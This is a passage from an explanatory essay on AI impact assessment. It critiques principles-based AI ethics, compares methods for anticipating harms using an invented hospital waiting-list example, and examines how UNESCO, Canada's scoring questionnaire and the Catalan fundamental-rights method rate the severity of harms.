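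The standard also leaves much of the technical work open, with no specific guidance on designing algorithms for fairness or privacy (ISO/IEC/IEEE, 2022). An earlier overview, *Value-based Engineering for Ethics by Design* (Spiekermann and Winkler, 2020), lists the difficulty of measuring how ethical a system is among the method's challenges.

The Impact-AI method brings the disciplines together around two political ideas, the public interest and sustainability. Researchers at Germany's Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society designed it with Greenpeace and another campaigning organisation, mainly for projects that claim to use AI "for good". *Impact Matters!* argues that both ideas are more concrete than ethical values, because courts, governments and researchers have long worked with them. It acknowledges that no definition of the public interest is universally accepted,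 so the method examines how a project pursues it: whether the project publicly justifies its use of AI, promotes equality, lets affected people shape the design, has technical safeguards, and allows outsiders to check its claims.

The researchers treat public interest and sustainability as equals that correct each other. People who argue from the public interest tend to think of a particular community in the present, while those who argue from sustainability think of the whole planet and later generations. A town's residents might want an AI service whose energy use does damage elsewhere, and an assessor who used only one of the ideas could miss either what the residents want or the damage. Within sustainability, the researchers rank the environment first, society second and the economy last, because they hold that society and the economy depend on the environment.

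Auditors hold at least four interviews with a project's organisational and technical leads, covering 218 questions, then rate the project on 32 criteria using a five-step scale from green to red. The interviews range from decision-making to hardware disposal, so social science contributes to the method as well as the content. But auditors interview users and affected people only where they think it necessary, even though the method emphasises participation. The researchers had completed two of 15 planned audits when they described the method. They designed it for outside auditors examining systems already in use, but a team could still use some of the questions before launch, such as how exactly the project's work should lead to the benefit it promises.

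### The objection from medicine

All these frameworks assume that people who agree on principles or values can then apply them. Mittelstadt doubts this. He argues that medicine could put its four principles into practice because it had four other things that AI development lacks.

Doctors share an aim, the patient's health, and have a fiduciary duty to put the patient's interests first. AI developers have no equivalent of the patient, and those in companies answer to shareholders. Doctors also have a long professional history. The American Medical Association's first code, from 1847, was paternalistic, and the profession learned only gradually, partly through scandals, to give more weight to patients' choices. Medicine has ethics committees and hospital policies that turn principles into working rules, so doctors seldom need to invoke the principles themselves. Doctors can also lose their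 licences, while software engineers expelled from their professional association can generally keep working.

Mittelstadt cites a study which found that the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, a large professional body, had little effect on the decisions of software engineers and students. He also cites a meta-analysis covering many workplaces, which found no discernible effect from merely having a code. Codes made a difference only where organisations enforced them and built them into their culture. He also argues that the apparent consensus on principles such as "fairness" is shallow, because people who sign up to them can sincerely mean incompatible things.

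Few people now argue that ethical principles are enough. *Technology as uncharted territory* (2024) reports that many AI ethicists consider the focus on principles inadequate at best. Most replies discuss how much of the gap left by principles someone can fill.

*What do we teach to engineering students* (2024) blames a watered-down version of the approach, in which AI guidelines took over the principles but left out specification, the work of narrowing them down. This is a fair answer to the charge of vagueness, and several groups have since tried to do that work. Spiekermann and Winkler quote Mittelstadt's complaint and present IEEE 7000 as a remedy. Taddeo, Blanchard and Thomas (2024), in *From AI ethics principles to practices*, propose that an independent ethics board interpret the principles for defence systems and derive criteria from them. Methods now exist, but Mittelstadt asked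 for proven ones, and a handful of case studies is weak evidence that they work.

Others reply that principles work indirectly, by changing what developers regard as normal. Engineers who are used to talking about fairness may notice problems that engineers who talk only about speed would miss, and may resent rules less when they are introduced. The research on ethics codes is compatible with this but suggests that the culture will not change unless someone enforces the code.

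Enforcement is the hardest part to address. *P4AI* (2021) adds it to the four principles as a fifth, but legislation can do more because a principle carries no penalties. Mittelstadt wrote that the principles-based approach could count as a success if it led to a unified law with clear duties towards users and the people whose data the systems process. The EU AI Act partly does this by giving providers and deployers duties, though none are as strong as a doctor's duty to a patient. Mantelero notes that the Act sets no specific fine for deployers who neglect the fundamental rights assessment. It leaves penalties to the member states, which may be lenient with public bodies.

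The objection is also weaker against a public deployer than against a private developer. A benefits office exists to serve claimants, works under public law, and has to respond to appeals and to questions from elected politicians. Mittelstadt acknowledges that commitments to the public may be implicit in such institutions. An assessment by the office can rely on duties that already bind it. The firm that sells the tool has fewer such duties, so a claim in its own assessment that it has "considered fairness" deserves more suspicion.

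### Does a list of principles need a theory beneath it?

A list of principles might be incoherent even if it is well enforced. The philosophers K. Danner Clouser and Bernard Gert argued in 1990 that the four principles of medical ethics come from different moral theories and that nothing unifies them. They thought the principles serve at best as a checklist and at worst confuse people who expect guidance from them.

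Even a checklist is useful in an impact assessment. People who hold different ethical theories can also agree on a surprising amount. Beauchamp leaned towards utilitarianism and Childress towards an ethics of duty, yet they wrote the four principles together. IEEE 7000 uses the differences between theories to find more potential harms. Its three questions turn up more than any one of them would alone, and nobody has to decide which theory is true.

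The benefits office could address many of the ethical concerns by paying claimants during checks. This would satisfy the utilitarian because it prevents most of the suffering at little cost, the capability theorist because families could still pay their rent, and the defender of duties because the office would no longer penalise people before finding an error.

If the office does this, people with irregular earnings still face a 30% chance of a check, against 5% for everyone else. A utilitarian may be content, since a check means little more than some paperwork for the claimant. A defender of duties may still object that the office singles people out for what others like them have done. More data would not settle this disagreement, and neither would an appeal to fairness, since both sides can make one. Mittelstadt thinks such disagreements are a normal part of ethics rather than a failure,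 but he also argues that each step from a principle to a working rule needs its own justification. If the office keeps the 30% rate, it has to explain why it preferred one view of fairness to the other, and claimants need to know who made that choice.

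## How do assessors find harms that have not happened yet?

Someone had to notice the benefits office's 30% rate of checks before the office could argue about it. Many harms are harder to see before launch, and assessors have several methods to look for them. In the invented case below, three of these methods would reveal quite different problems.

A hospital clinic sees 100 patients and receives 100 new referrals each week, and has 800 people waiting. Apart from emergencies, it takes people in order of arrival, so everyone waits about eight weeks. Its managers want to buy a tool that reads each patient's referral letter and medical record, predicts how soon the patient's condition will get worse, and puts the most urgent cases first. A clerk would then offer appointments by text message, starting at the top of the list.

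### Lists of harms

The simplest method is to work through a list. The team starts with a description of the system and either a checklist of questions about particular harms and safeguards or a taxonomy that sorts harms into categories. For each item, the team asks how the system could cause that kind of harm. It ends up with a set of possible harms grouped under fixed headings.

A taxonomy by the Google researcher Renee Shelby and colleagues has 20 categories in five groups. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2025) use the five groups in *Measuring What Matters*, and a team could apply them to the clinic like this:

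- **Allocative harm** (losing resources or opportunities): patients who rarely see a doctor have thin records, so the tool may underrate them and make them wait longer.
- **Quality-of-service harm** (a system that works worse for some people): the tool may misread letters from doctors who write very briefly.
- **Representational harm** (reinforcing a demeaning view of a group): the tool may learn from old notes in which doctors dismissed some patients' pain as exaggerated.
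- **Interpersonal harm** (including loss of privacy): a receptionist could look up a neighbour's score.
- **Social system harm** (damage to institutions or society): people who distrust the tool may stop going to the doctor.

That is a useful result for an hour's work. But the headings only name kinds of harm, not how a system might cause them. A team could fill in all five and still miss what may be the worst problem in this clinic, which comes from how the queue moves.

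A list of harms also depends on where its compilers looked. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021), from the AI company DeepMind, sorts risks into six areas, from discrimination to automation and environmental damage. In *RealHarm* (2025), Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues at the AI testing company Giskard criticise most research of this kind for starting from regulations and theory, and build their own categories from publicly reported failures of language model applications. Misinformation was the most common hazard, and the organisations that deployed the systems suffered mainly damage to their reputations. These findings are useful for assessing a chatbot, but an incident becomes public only if someone notices and reports it. For example, a patient who waits too long because of a low score would probably never find out that they had been scored.

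### Mapping the people affected

A team can also start with people instead of kinds of harm. The team reads a description of how the system will be used, lists everyone affected, including patients' families, and asks how the system could harm each of them.

Buçinca, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *AHA!*, recommend recording the answers in an "ethical matrix", a table that researchers first developed for thinking about biotechnology in food production. The rows are people, the columns are ways in which the system may behave, and each cell describes what that behaviour would do to that person. For the clinic, part of the matrix might look like this:

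| | The score is too low | The score is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | Gets worse while waiting | Has no mobile phone, misses the text and loses the appointment |
| Daughter who cares for him | Takes more unpaid leave | Has to get time off at short notice, because the order changes daily |
| Family doctor | Spends time on appeals | Learns which phrases raise a score, at the expense of other doctors' patients |
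| Clerk | Takes the blame for the mistake | Cannot explain to callers why others went first |

The daughter and the clerk did not come up under any of the five headings. The right-hand column is also useful, because Buçinca and colleagues' columns all cover errors, such as false positives and false negatives, and a team that copied their layout would miss that half of the table.

But each cell concerns one person at a time, so the team may still miss the tool's effect on the queue as a whole. People also disagree about who belongs in the rows. In a study of *Farsight* (2024), a tool that helps people building AI applications identify possible harms, some participants thought it important that pupils without a maths tutoring app might feel left behind. Others refused to count harms to people who do not use the system.

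### Tracing hazards

Safety engineers first describe the whole operation, including staff and routines, and identify the outcomes they want to avoid. They then work out how the operation could lead to those outcomes, and list the hazards, safe limits and controls.

Rismani and colleagues define a hazard more exactly, as what arises when an attribute goes beyond a set limit. An attribute is an observable property of the system or one of its parts.

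In the clinic, one attribute is the longest time anyone has been waiting. It now stays near eight weeks because nobody can move ahead of anyone else. With the tool, 100 new patients would join each week, and those with higher scores would go ahead of someone with a painful but stable knee. That person could keep being passed over for a year, even if every score was correct.

The clinic's usual statistics could hide this. The patients it sees in any week have waited about eight weeks. In its first week, the tool would pick the 100 most urgent cases from the whole list. If urgency is unrelated to waiting time, these patients would have waited about four weeks on average. The managers would see the average wait fall by half, because the figure leaves out everyone who is still waiting. A team that spotted the hazard could limit waits to, say, 16 weeks and have the tool add points for each week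 a patient has been on the list.

Failure modes and effects analysis, an older form of hazard analysis, would probably miss the problem. Engineers using it list the ways a system could fail, then the effects, causes and remedies, but in this case nothing fails. Rismani and colleagues favour an approach that treats safety as depending on how the technology, the people and the organisation interact.

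Even so, a hazard analysis starts from outcomes that someone has already decided to avoid. Engineers worried about late treatment would have no particular reason to ask whether the clerk can explain the order to callers, or whether a receptionist might look up a neighbour.

Existing research gives assessors limited help in choosing what to measure. Rismani and colleagues collected 791 measures of ethical qualities from 257 academic articles. About 57% of the measures assessed the model and 43% its output, while only 25% assessed how people interact with that output (some assessed more than one). Few came with guidance on how bad a result should be before anyone changes the system.

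### Anticipatory technology ethics

So far the team has known what the tool is for and where it will be used. Philip Brey, a philosopher at the University of Twente in the Netherlands, had an earlier stage in mind when he proposed anticipatory technology ethics in 2012. The team begins with forecasts, which it takes from technical experts and from existing studies of the future. It compares them with a checklist of ethical concerns (harms and risks, rights, justice, and well-being), and does so at three levels:

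- **technology**: a general technique, such as predicting illness from medical records
- **artifact**: a product built with the technique, such as software that ranks patients
- **application**: a particular use of the product, such as this clinic's use, with its text messages

Listing the ethical issues at each level helps the team decide who should deal with them. Anyone who trains a predictive model on medical records has to worry about patients whose records contain little information. Any product that ranks a queue purely by score could let some people be overtaken endlessly, so the supplier could fix this once for all its customers. The clinic itself has to deal with the missed text messages.

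The drawback is that issues identified from the technology itself tend to be very general, while those identified from its applications are only as reliable as the forecasts behind them. A team that studied medical prediction ten years ahead might well have warned about sparse patient records, but it could hardly have known how this clinic would contact its patients.

### Stories and workshops

A team writes a scenario by describing what happens over time when a particular person encounters the system in a particular setting, and then checks the story for harms. Suppose a clinic uses a tool to score the urgency of patients on its waiting list, and one of them is a bus driver who works nights. The clinic's text offering him an appointment arrives while he is asleep, and by the time he replies, someone else has taken it. The clerk records that he did not respond, and the tool lowers his score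 because it counts a missed reply as evidence that a problem is not urgent. A story makes this kind of vicious circle easy to see because each event has to lead to the next.

*When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia, 2026) describes two ways to look for harms more systematically. In a Futures Wheel, the team writes a development, such as everyone using the system, in the middle of a page and draws three rings around it. The first ring lists the consequences of the development, and each later ring lists the consequences of the ring before it. In empathy mapping, the team picks one person and notes what that person would see, hear, say, do, think and feel.

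Some evidence suggests that stories help people think of a wider range of harms. In *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 45 participants, mostly with technical backgrounds, to describe the benefits and harms of a health application. One group started straight away, another first read stories written by a language model, and a third discussed such stories with simulated experts. In the group without stories, 79% of the harms fell into three of 17 categories: health and well-being, loss of a service, and privacy.

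The researchers measured variety by entropy, which rises as answers spread more evenly across categories. The scores correspond to an even spread over about five categories without stories, eight with stories, and thirteen with stories and discussion. But some participants may have repeated harms from what they had read, and greater variety does not make the harms more likely or more serious.

The kind of story also seems to matter. In *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* ("RAI" stands for responsible AI), Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025) observed about 22 hours of meetings and other work at a technology organisation. Many data scientists there regarded ethics forms as extra paperwork. One skipped the fairness section, and one team filled in its forms afterwards to show clients that it had complied.

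The researchers then gave 29 practitioners either ordinary stories about harm or surprising ones. In one surprising story, maintenance software learns that hardly anyone uses a building's accessible lift and postpones its repairs. The lift then breaks down while the one employee who depends on it is inside. Practitioners who read surprising stories spent ten times as long looking for harms and found five times as many new categories. But the researchers designed these stories to be severe as well as surprising, so they could draw attention away from less dramatic harms that happen more often.

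A team that writes its own stories is still limited by its imagination. In a workshop, the team instead describes the system plainly to the people it would affect, asks what they expect to happen, and records the harms in their words. Patients may know that the clinic's calls show up as an unknown number, or that the last bus leaves at five. They may also object to the whole idea and ask why the hospital does not hire another doctor, an objection that the team's forms may have no place to record.

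Workshops can also miss people and harms. The bus driver will be asleep during an afternoon session, and participants are unlikely to spot the overtaking problem unless someone explains how the ranking works. Researchers have tested these methods mostly with people unlike the driver. Govers and colleagues, for example, recruited through universities and companies rather than patient groups, even though one of their cases was a system for allocating donor kidneys.

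### Do forms and tools help people find more harms?

In *Assessing AI Impact Assessments*, Johnson and Heidari (2023) tried out three impact assessment templates on 38 students taking a course on AI and society. The templates came from the Canadian government, a council of US federal technology officials and Microsoft. In teams of three or four, students played a machine learning scientist, a product manager and one or two user representatives at a company with a lifelike video chat agent. Half of the teams assessed the agent as a product for any use, and half as a tool for first-round job interviews. All students answered a questionnaire before and after the exercise, within a single 80-minute class.

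Half of the students changed their minds about which value was most urgent for their product. On a five-point scale, their average concern about generative AI rose from 4.00 to 4.32, and their rating of machine learning experts' responsibility for dealing with harms rose from 4.24 to 4.50. Several students named issues that nobody had listed beforehand, such as job losses.

Johnson and Heidari ran no significance tests. They also had no group that talked for the same length of time without a form, so discussion alone might have had the same effect. The differences between the forms are better evidence of the forms' influence, because all the teams had a discussion. The five students who named stereotyping as a new concern had all used Microsoft's template. Several who used the US form worried about children, and it was the only form with a question about them. This fits Spiekermann and Winkler's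 warning about lists, and means that what a form leaves out also matters.

The students also found faults relevant to the clinic. Some said that yes-or-no questions hid important differences, and technical students did not understand the legal terms. One pointed out that the Canadian form accepted any in-house procedure as a mitigation without specifying what it should contain.

Language models could in principle fill the gaps in a form. Buçinca and colleagues tested this with GPT-3, a model from 2020. They turned each cell of the ethical matrix into a short unfinished scene ("you may be harmed because…"), which 98 crowd workers and the model then completed. Of the 4,113 answers, which covered five kinds of system, only 7% were nonsense or did not describe harms. For a system that diagnoses disease, the crowd produced an average of 8.2 kinds of harm for each type of affected person, the model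 7.7, and the two together 11.0. Some of that gain must come from having about twice as many answers. Nine responsible AI professionals reviewed the results and found harms they thought they would have missed, but noted that users would have to review harms instead of imagining them, which could also be demanding.

The *Farsight* experiment tested whether people learn anything from using such a tool. First, 42 Google employees listed harms from an email summariser without help. For another application, they then used either the full tool, a simpler version or a written guide that combined Microsoft's questions about harm with the taxonomy by Shelby and colleagues. Finally, they listed harms from an article summariser, again without help. Those who had used the full tool found 2.4 more harms than at the start, and those who had used the simpler version found 3.0 more. Those who had used the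 guide found slightly fewer, perhaps because it had tired some of them.

At first, most participants looked for technical failures, such as a wrong summary. After using any of the three aids, more of them began by asking who would use the feature and for what.

The seven raters, who included four of the researchers, rated the extra harms as no more likely or severe than the others. But they hardly agreed with one another (kappa was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity), so the study could easily have missed a difference in quality.

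Both tools used models that are long out of date. Govers and colleagues ran a newer experiment in the summer of 2025, with 54 people in ten workshops. Teams assessed either a chatbot companion or the kidney allocation system. Half the teams had a tool based on GPT-4.1 that could offer hints, group ideas and look up related incidents when asked.

For the chatbot, the teams with the tool produced 242 benefits, risks and mitigations, against 163 for the teams without it, and outside raters found their ideas more plausible. For kidney allocation, the totals were 138 and 98, and the ratings hardly differed. (Govers and colleagues put this increase at 22%, but their own counts give 41%.)

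But most of the additional ideas were benefits and mitigations, and the number of risks rose only from 80 to 96 for the chatbot and from 42 to 46 for kidney allocation. Only one team worked on each combination of case, brainstorming method and assistance, so a single lively group could explain differences of that size. The risks people thought of themselves tended to concern society and the long term, while the model's suggestions were mostly problems with the capabilities of AI models. One participant noticed that the team became less critical of the tool's suggestions when time was short.

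After using the tool, participants felt less anxious about the chatbot and were more willing to recommend it to friends. Govers and colleagues count this as an improvement, but it could equally be a warning sign, because an assessor who feels better about a system may look less hard for its faults. In the classroom study, by contrast, concern went up.

Today's models are much stronger than GPT-4.1, so the weak result for kidney allocation may no longer hold. Lack of local knowledge will probably remain a problem, because even a very capable model can only guess that the clinic contacts patients by text unless someone tells it.

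Other researchers have tried to give models better evidence. *Towards Leveraging News Media to Support Impact Assessment of AI Technologies* describes models trained further on news reports of harm, because frameworks designed by experts may overlook social and cultural effects. Tang, Zhang and Huang (2026), in *RiskLens*, match a new product against 2,034 past incidents by comparing the wording of the descriptions and eight features, such as the technology and its intended users. Their tool beat a generic alternative in 86% of comparisons, but a language model judged these comparisons, and the tool had been trained on another model's ratings of relevance. The 21 people who tried it noticed missing considerations, such as vulnerable groups and existing safeguards, and the researchers added 13 features based on their comments.

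In these experiments, researchers counted the predicted harms, measured their variety or had people or models rate them, but none checked whether the harms later occurred. A long and varied list is better than a short one if someone has time to sort it, but it may still omit the harm that matters most. A stronger test would be to give teams the original plans of systems now in use and compare their predictions with what happened. If a language model made the predictions, the systems would have to be recent enough that its training data did not include the results.

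### Why early assessment is hard, and what repetition can do

Many students in the classroom study complained that they knew too little about their product to assess it. One said the form seemed "designed for more fleshed out products rather than just ideas". As Johnson and Heidari point out, some forms ask about training data and model design before a team has settled either, but a team that waits until it has settled them will already have spent money on them.

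Assessors looking for future harms face the Collingridge dilemma, named after David Collingridge, who described it in a 1980 book. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but cannot foresee its effects well. By the time the effects are clear, the technology is part of ordinary life, and changing it is slow and expensive.

The usual reply is that teams should repeat the assessment while the system is in use, as Stahl and colleagues and UNESCO both recommend. This would help a lot in the clinic. Even if nobody foresaw the overtaking problem, someone could check after three months how long the patients at the bottom of the list had been waiting, and the supplier could then add points for waiting time.

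Some harm is irreversible by the time assessors repeat the assessment. If the tool misjudged a patient whose cancer has since spread, a second assessment can only protect later patients. Repeating the assessment therefore works best for harms that appear early and that people can undo.

Like the benefits office, the clinic may have reorganised its staff around the tool by then. It may also have signed a five-year contract, and its managers may have reported the shorter average wait as a success. The second assessment would then be better informed than the first but have less influence.

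A second assessment will not necessarily find more than the first. Patients who gave up waiting and paid for private treatment, or put up with the pain, are no longer on the list, so they are missing from the data. The same people using the same form will probably also overlook the same things. A repeated assessment needs new information, for example from interviews with people who left the list or from a comparison with a clinic that still treats patients in order of arrival.

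Collingridge advised favouring technologies that remain easy to correct. The clinic could negotiate a short contract and keep its old procedure in working order. It could also run the tool in the background for a few months, while still seeing patients in order of arrival, and check which patients the tool would have left waiting. This would reveal the overtaking problem before it hurt anyone, but not how family doctors would change their letters to get higher scores, because they have no reason to do so until the scores affect when patients are seen.

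## How is the seriousness of a possible harm rated?

A team may identify fifty possible harms but have time to address only ten. It therefore rates each one, usually by severity and likelihood, and starts with the highest rated. Under some frameworks, the ratings also determine which safeguards an organisation must adopt. This means a team can foresee a harm but fail to prevent it because it rated the harm too low.

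### Grades without a formula

UNESCO splits severity into gravity, extent and remediability, which means how fully people could be restored to their earlier situation. Teams rate likelihood separately. For extent, the team lists who would suffer and notes whether the effects would be short-, medium- or long-term or intergenerational, but doesn't assign a grade. The other scales have four grades each, listed here from worst to mildest. The same harm can fall in a different row of each column.

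| Gravity | Remediability | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic: death, irreversible injury, loss of liberty, or the loss of a whole community's welfare | Very low: the harm may be permanent, as with death or lasting illness | Very high: highly probable |
| Critical: significant and enduring damage to dignity, autonomy, or physical or mental integrity | Low: people recover with serious difficulty, as after economic loss or worsening health | High: probable |
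| Serious: temporary damage of the same kinds | Medium: people recover with some difficulty, as with extra costs or stress | Medium: possible |
| Moderate or minor: no such damage, even temporary | High: people recover easily, as when they lose time correcting a record | Low: improbable |

The number of victims does not affect how serious a harm is rated. A harm can be catastrophic even if only some of the people affected by the system suffer it, so a system that might kill one patient belongs in the top grade.

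Suppose a check in the benefits office delays a family's payment by three weeks and the rent is late. The team might rate this harm serious rather than critical, since the damage is temporary, and give it medium remediability, since the office can pay the arrears but cannot undo the stress. If the landlord evicts the family, the harm is probably critical and its remediability low. The two outcomes need separate rows, even though they start with the same check. If the team used a single row for "late payments", it would have to choose one grade for both, and most teams would presumably choose the grade for the more common outcome.

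Likelihood is hard to rate because it can mean the chance that a harm happens to anyone or to a given person. UNESCO defines it as the probability that the impact will occur, without specifying which. The office's tool delays 700 correct claims a year out of 9,000, so somebody is practically certain to face a needless delay, but the chance for any one careful claimant is about 8%. Two colleagues could therefore honestly rate the likelihood of this harm as "very high" and "low".

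The scales also overlap. Gravity already depends on whether damage is temporary, enduring or irreversible, so permanence alone gives an injury the worst grades for gravity and remediability, and a long timescale. This matters little if the team reads the grades side by side, but if someone converts them to numbers and adds them up, the total counts permanence two or three times.

UNESCO provides no rule for combining the grades. It follows the UN Guiding Principles on which harms to deal with first, but a team still has to decide how a critical, improbable harm compares with a minor one that is almost certain. UNESCO acknowledges that severity varies with the situation, with stakeholders' perspectives and with "the arbitrary judgement of project teams", and it encourages teams to explain every grade at length. The explanation is often more useful than the grade because it gives outsiders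 an assumption they can check, as in "serious, because we assume that no landlord will evict anyone within three weeks".

### Canada's points

Federal departments in Canada, which must complete the government's questionnaire, get a number at the end. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, whose guidance dates from 28 May 2026, the questionnaire has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, worth up to 77. The risk points form the "raw impact score". The mitigation points affect the result only through a single test:

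- If a department earns less than 80% of the available mitigation points, its raw score stands.
- If it earns 80% or more, it deducts 15% from its raw score.

The department then expresses the result as a percentage of 169, which determines the system's impact level. Level I (little or no impact) runs up to 25%, Level II (moderate) to 50%, Level III (high) to 75%, and Level IV (very high) to 100%.

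Suppose a department scores 90 of 169 risk points for a tool like the benefits office's. That is 53.3%, or Level III ("high" impact). If it also scores 62 of the 77 mitigation points, or 80.5%, it deducts 15% from its risk points. This leaves 76.5 points, or 45.3%, which is Level II ("moderate" impact). With one fewer mitigation point, it would have 79.2%, get no deduction and stay at Level III.

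The first 61 mitigation points did not change the score by themselves. A department with 30 points could double that number and still have the same score. Even when a department earns the deduction, its system may stay at the same level. A system with 110 risk points is at Level III with the deduction (55.3%) or without it (65.1%). Only systems with roughly 86 to 99 risk points can drop from Level III to Level II. Because the deduction is a percentage, it removes more points from riskier systems, such as 13.5 from a score of 90 and 22.5 from a score of 150.

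The test does not measure whether the mitigations address the risks. Questions about consultation carry 10 of the 77 mitigation points, and questions about data quality, fair procedure and privacy carry the other 67. A department could score nothing for consultation and still qualify for the deduction if it scored at least 62 of the other 67 points. It would qualify even if the main danger of its tool was one that only claimants could have pointed out.

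The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat doesn't let a department lower its impact level just by carrying out the measures required at that level. The department has to complete a new assessment with updated information. But the new assessment contains the same mitigation questions, so measures that a department adopted because it was at Level III may later help it reach Level II, where some of the requirements are lighter.

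### What the weights reward

The risk points come from six areas:

| Area | Questions | Maximum points | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | 13.0% |
| System | 9 | 17 | 10.1% |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | 8.9% |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | 4.7% |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | 30.8% |
| Data | 16 | 55 | 32.5% |

The 20 impact questions cover most of the main ethical concerns: effects on rights, equality, dignity, health, income and ecosystems, how long a decision lasts, and whether it is reversible. The 16 data questions cover matters such as personal information, security classification and measures against bias. Although there are fewer data questions, they can add slightly more to the score than the impact questions can.

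It is reasonable to take data seriously, because poor data cause many of the harms in the impact section. Officials can also usually establish whether a system uses personal information, while its effect on dignity is a matter of opinion, and a score based on checkable facts is harder to fudge. Even so, the weights produce odd results at the extremes. A system with the maximum 52 points for impact, 8 for the decision and none for anything else would have 60 points, or 35.5%, which is Level II ("moderate impact"). A system with 55 points for data and no harmful effects would have 32.5%, which is also Level II. Real systems are unlikely to look like either, because a very harmful one will almost always pick up points in other areas. But even a system with the maximum impact score needs points for something other than its effects to reach Level III.

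The Secretariat sets each question's value by the amount of risk it adds or removes, though its guidance doesn't show how it worked out the values. When a department adds up points for unlike things, such as the secrecy of the data and harm to health, it treats a certain amount of one as equal to a certain amount of the other. The values are a choice, and different ones would have put some systems at a different level.

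When a department doesn't know an answer, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat instructs it to choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for questions about mitigation, because the department gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm, but it has the opposite effect for questions about risk, because an unknown risk is scored as low.

Suppose the firm that sold the ranking tool refuses to describe its training data, and true answers to the questions about that data would have added 6 points. The department then records 84 points (49.7%) instead of 90, which puts its system at Level II even before it takes any precautions. If the department had insisted on the information, the system would be at Level III, with heavier duties. The rule therefore gives a slight advantage to buyers who don't press their suppliers, and the advantage is greatest for opaque products, which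 outsiders have the most reason to worry about.

Scoring every missing answer as the worst case would also cause trouble, because departments know least at the start of design and many harmless projects would begin at Level IV. The low score might be acceptable as a provisional figure, since departments have to repeat the assessment before launch. But the same instruction applies then, when a missing answer means that the department is about to use a system it doesn't understand. If the department does find the missing answers and they raise the level, it may have to add human involvement to a process that it designed to run without any. A sensible team would calculate its score twice, once with the lowest options for the missing answers and once with the highest, and find out more if the two results fell in different levels.

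### Rating each right separately

The Catalan Data Protection Authority rejected a single score in its method for fundamental rights impact assessments (FRIAs), which the EU AI Act requires of certain organisations that use high-risk systems. Alessandro Mantelero, a professor at the Politecnico di Torino, led the work, and the authority presented the method to the Catalan parliament in January 2025. The authority's *GPA Global Privacy and Data Protection Awards 2025 Entry Form* (2025) reports that the Catalan government and the Croatian and Basque data protection authorities have adopted it. On 7 October 2026 the authority released free software that takes users through the method in six steps (Rijo, 2026, *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights*).

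A team first lists the rights that the system may affect. For each right, it grades four indicators as low, medium, high or very high. Their English names appear in DPD en Xarxa's *DPIA-FRIA Model Template*, a form from the Catalan network of data protection officers that combines this assessment with a data protection one:

- **Probability**: how likely the harmful outcome is.
- **Exposure**: how much of the identified population the system could affect, from very few people to nearly all.
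- **Gravity**: how badly it would interfere with people's exercise of the right.
- **Effort**: how hard it would be to overcome the harm and reverse its effects.

Effort is remediability turned upside down, with almost the same examples as UNESCO uses, from time lost on correcting information to death.

The team combines the indicators in pairs, using four-by-four grids. Probability and exposure give likelihood, while gravity and effort give severity. A third grid combines likelihood and severity into an overall grade for each right. In the benefits office, the team might grade the gravity of a stopped payment as high, because a family without savings can't buy food, and the effort as high, because a family that loses its home will struggle to find another. The severity for the right to social assistance would then be high. The team would repeat these steps for non-discrimination and data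 protection, choose mitigations, and grade everything again to see what risk remains.

AZOP (2025), Croatia's data protection agency, has published a translation of the method that explains its design. The method uses a grid because grids are fairly easy to use and explain. Its four grades leave no middle option for undecided assessors to choose, and the grid emphasizes high risks over small differences between low ones. The method has no grade for zero risk because its designers follow the general view in risk analysis that risk is never zero.

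The team ends with a separate grade for the effect on each right and does not combine the grades. AZOP explains that a small effect on data protection and a large one on freedom of expression do not make a "medium" effect overall, because handling a person's data well does not help them when the system suppresses their speech. The team may later find that a competing interest justifies some interference with a right, but it has to grade the interference first. Otherwise it could record a serious harm as a small one because it thought the harm was justified.

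*Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026) sets out a method for researchers who apply for EU grants and for the experts who review their projects. The note appeared under the European Commission's name but is not official EU guidance. According to *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026), the method also uses four levels for each right, without numerical scores or averaging across rights.

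Rating exposure solves part of the problem with likelihood, because a team can record how probable a harm is separately from how widely it could spread. But the exposure grade depends on which people the team counts. The tool ranks all 10,000 claims, so it could affect nearly everyone, which makes exposure "very high". The office checks only 1,000 of those claims, so a colleague might write "low". Among the 2,000 people with irregular earnings, the office checks 600, which suggests "medium". The grade is of little use unless the team states which population it covers.

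### Can anyone multiply "serious" by "unlikely"?

Grades such as low, medium and high are ordinal, meaning they show order but not the distance between grades. Teams often number such grades from 1 to 4 anyway, and multiply severity by likelihood to rank possible harms.

When a team scores harms by multiplying gravity by likelihood, the ranking can depend on the numbers it chose for the grades. If gravity is numbered from 1 to 4, a catastrophic harm of low likelihood scores 4 × 1 = 4 and a serious harm of high likelihood scores 2 × 3 = 6, so the team would deal with the serious harm first. If the same four grades were numbered 1, 5, 20 and 100, their order would be unchanged, but the catastrophic harm would score 100 and the serious harm 15. The team had no evidence for its choice of numbers, and nothing in the definitions of the grades makes a catastrophe exactly twice as bad as a serious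 harm.

UNESCO avoids this by not combining its grades, and the Catalan designers avoid it by using a grid instead of multiplication. Somebody still has to decide whether a very severe but improbable harm counts as medium or high, but a printed grid makes that judgement visible, so a critic can point to the square she disagrees with.

Broad grades also lose information, so a grid can rank two harms in the wrong order. Suppose the benefits office treats chances below 10% as low and chances from 10% to 40% as medium, and gives all delays of 8 to 30 days the same gravity grade. Group A has a 9% chance of a 28-day delay, and Group B has an 11% chance of a 9-day delay. The average delay per person is about 2.5 days in Group A and about one day in Group B. But Group A's likelihood is graded low and Group B's medium. Because their gravity grades are the same, the grid cannot rank Group A's harm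 higher and may well rank it lower.

For most harms, assessors have no such figures before launch, and a rough ranking is then better than none, as defenders of grading usually argue. A team that considers likelihood and severity separately also avoids the common mistake of dismissing a terrible outcome because it is improbable. But this defence doesn't apply where figures exist. The office knows from its trial how many correct claims it would delay, and could find out roughly how many families miss the rent when a payment is three weeks late. It should write those numbers next to the grade, because nobody can work them out from the word "medium".

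### Whom a total leaves out

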